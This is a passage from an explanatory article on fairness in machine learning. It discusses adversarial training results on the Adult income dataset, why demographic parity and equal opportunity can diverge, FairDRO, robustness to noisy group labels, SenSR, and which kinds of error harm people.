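| Adversarial, τ = 0.025 | 72.7 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 76.4 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 69.1 | 9.1 | −3.0 | 74.3 | 10.0 | −8.7 |
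| Adversarial, τ = 0.005 | 61.1 | 1.3 | −17.9 | 69.9 | 4.1 | −21.6 |

A budget of 0.015 roughly halved the parity gap. It lowered balanced accuracy by 4.9 points for logistic regression and 3.2 for the network, but under the strongest attack both models were still more accurate than with standard training, by 3.2 and 8.3 points respectively. It also reversed the average opportunity gap. For logistic regression this reversal was smaller than the variation between runs, but with the tightest budget the reversal was large for both models.

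Parity improved mostly because fewer men received positive predictions. At τ = 0.015, the share of men with a positive prediction fell by 8.4 points for logistic regression, while the share of women rose by 1.0. For the network, the share of men fell by 6.4 points and the share of women rose by 1.8. Rivas and Frank describe this as partly levelling down.

In their results, adversarial training improved balanced accuracy for women, the minority group, only when the model was under attack. On clean inputs, it lowered women's balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 69.1% for logistic regression and from 77.2% to 76.1% for the network. Under the strongest attack, it raised women's balanced accuracy by 3.8 points for logistic regression and 6.0 points for the network.

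The study did not test a parity budget with standard training, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes parity harder or easier to achieve. It also covers only one dataset.

### Why parity and opportunity can diverge

Rivas and Frank explain the reversal with an identity. Let π be the share of a group with a positive true label, TPR its true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. A group's share of positive predictions is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Subtracting women's share from men's and rearranging gives:

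parity gap = π_m × (TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − π_m) × (FPR_m − FPR_w) + (π_m − π_w) × (TPR_w − FPR_w)

The first term contains the opportunity gap, the second the difference in false-positive rates, and the third the difference in how common high incomes are. These terms can cancel. Suppose half of each group has a positive label, and a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% for group A. For group B, both rates are 50%. The parity gap is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−30) + 0 = 0 points. Both groups receive positive predictions half the time, although the predictions for group B are no better than chance.

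On Adult, the group rates that Rivas and Frank report imply that about 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. For logistic regression with standard training, the three terms are about 3.8, 5.6 and 9.5 points. The last term, half of the parity gap, would remain even if the model's true-positive and false-positive rates for men matched its rates for women. A perfectly accurate model would have a parity gap of about 20 points, slightly more than this model's. Improving accuracy, with or without attacks, therefore does not lead to demographic parity on these data.

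The opportunity gap, men's true-positive rate minus women's, can reverse. In logistic regression at τ = 0.015, men's rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5. This combined shift of 20.3 points exceeded the original gap of 17.3, so the gap ended at −3.0 points, with women's rate higher than men's.

### Building a fairness criterion into DRO

DRO can also pursue equality directly. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, introduce FairDRO, which applies a separate worst case within each class:

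minimise over θ: average over classes y of [ max over q of Σ q_a × (loss of group a in class y) ]

The weights q add up to one and lie in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ around equal weights. As in Zhi and colleagues' class-based method, the worst-case loss is the average group loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the group losses. Because FairDRO allows negative weights, this formula holds for a ball of any size.

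If the loss counts errors, the standard deviation of two groups' average losses is half the accuracy gap between them. FairDRO therefore penalises accuracy gaps within each class, and closing all of them gives equalised odds when there are two classes. In practice, training needs a smooth loss instead of a count of errors. Jung and colleagues report that FairDRO trades off accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods on tabular, image and text data.

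Because of the negative weights, the objective can improve when the better-served group does worse, which is known as levelling down. Suppose two groups have error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in some class, and ρ is 4. The weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and the worst case is 0.4. If only the better-served group's error changes, rising to 0.2, the worst case falls to 0.35. Under group DRO it would stay at 0.3. With two groups, FairDRO can reward levelling down only when ρ is above 1. At ρ = 0.25, the same change raises the worst case from 0.25 to 0.275. A developer who uses FairDRO should therefore check each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

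### Uncertain group labels

Fairness constraints usually require group labels, which may be wrong. People may give false answers about their religion or sexual orientation, and a developer may guess someone's social class from a postcode. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a model satisfies a constraint such as demographic parity for the recorded groups, it violates the constraint for a true group by at most γ, the share of that group's members with a wrong label. This assumes that the recorded group is as large as the true one.

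With γ = 0.15, a group that appears to have a 30% rate of positive predictions could have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 45%. Wang and colleagues use DRO to remove this uncertainty:

minimise over θ: average loss, subject to: for every group, the constraint holds for all distributions within γ of the recorded group

The worst case here applies to the fairness constraint rather than to accuracy. A model that meets the condition is certain to satisfy the constraint for the true groups, but it may be much less accurate because it must also satisfy the constraint under label errors that never occurred.

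Their other method is less cautious because it uses more information. It requires a small dataset with both true and recorded groups, which shows how often each true group appears under each recorded label. It then trains using only the assignments of people to groups that fit these frequencies. The recorded groups can describe a different attribute from the true groups, such as country of residence instead of language spoken at home. In two case studies, both methods satisfied the constraints for the true groups on average, but training on the recorded labels did not.

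### Treating a change of group as an attack

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Jung and colleagues cite SenSR, a method developed by Yurochkin and colleagues (2019), as a use of DRO for this purpose. SenSR works like adversarial training, but the permitted changes are mainly ones linked to a sensitive attribute, such as replacing a typically male name on a job application with a typically female one. Training then lowers the loss on the altered applications, so robustness to these changes is itself the fairness goal.

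Suppose a linear model scores applicants as x + 0.5s, where x measures experience and s is 1 for one sex and −1 for the other. An attacker who can change only s can move the score by a full point. Giving s zero weight prevents this. But if an applicant's sports club reveals their sex and the attacker cannot change the club, training can shift the weight from s to the club. The permitted changes must therefore include such proxies.

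The attacks in Rivas and Frank's study changed numerical fields such as working hours but left categorical fields unchanged, including one with values such as "husband" and "wife". Moayeri and colleagues' work on spurious features suggests that such attacks could make a model rely more on the unchanged fields. This may be why the opportunity gap for logistic regression rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points, though Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation.

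SenSR depends on a measure of which people count as similar. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that such a measure is hard to define for many real tasks. A model can also satisfy individual fairness without being accurate, since giving everyone the same prediction treats similar people the same.

### Whom an error harms

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their own method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because it may protect the wrong groups. They also argue that fairness is fundamentally about causes, such as whether a person's race affected a decision, and that a method based only on losses can address such questions only in part. And because the method works for almost any task, it cannot enforce a specific requirement such as equal approval rates.

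Accuracy is a better target when errors harm the person the model serves. Diana and colleagues give the examples of medical care and predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most families in the child-risk example are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate to match another's would not transfer anything from the rich to the poor. Mittelstadt and colleagues also treat accuracy in cancer screening as valuable in itself. The same reasoning applies to speech recognition, where every user wants the system to recognize their words correctly.

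Loan applicants and lenders can have different interests. An applicant who would repay wants an accurate decision, but one who might not repay may still want the loan. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that minimax fairness assumes all harm comes from inaccuracy or high loss, so it misses the harm to a group that the model correctly predicts to be poorer and then turns down more often.

The label can also be a poor measure of what matters, even in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe systems that estimate how ill patients are from the cost of their past care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has had worse access to doctors, so that patient's care has cost $3,000 and the other's has cost $5,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly has perfect worst-group accuracy, but it ranks the patient with worse access as needing less care.
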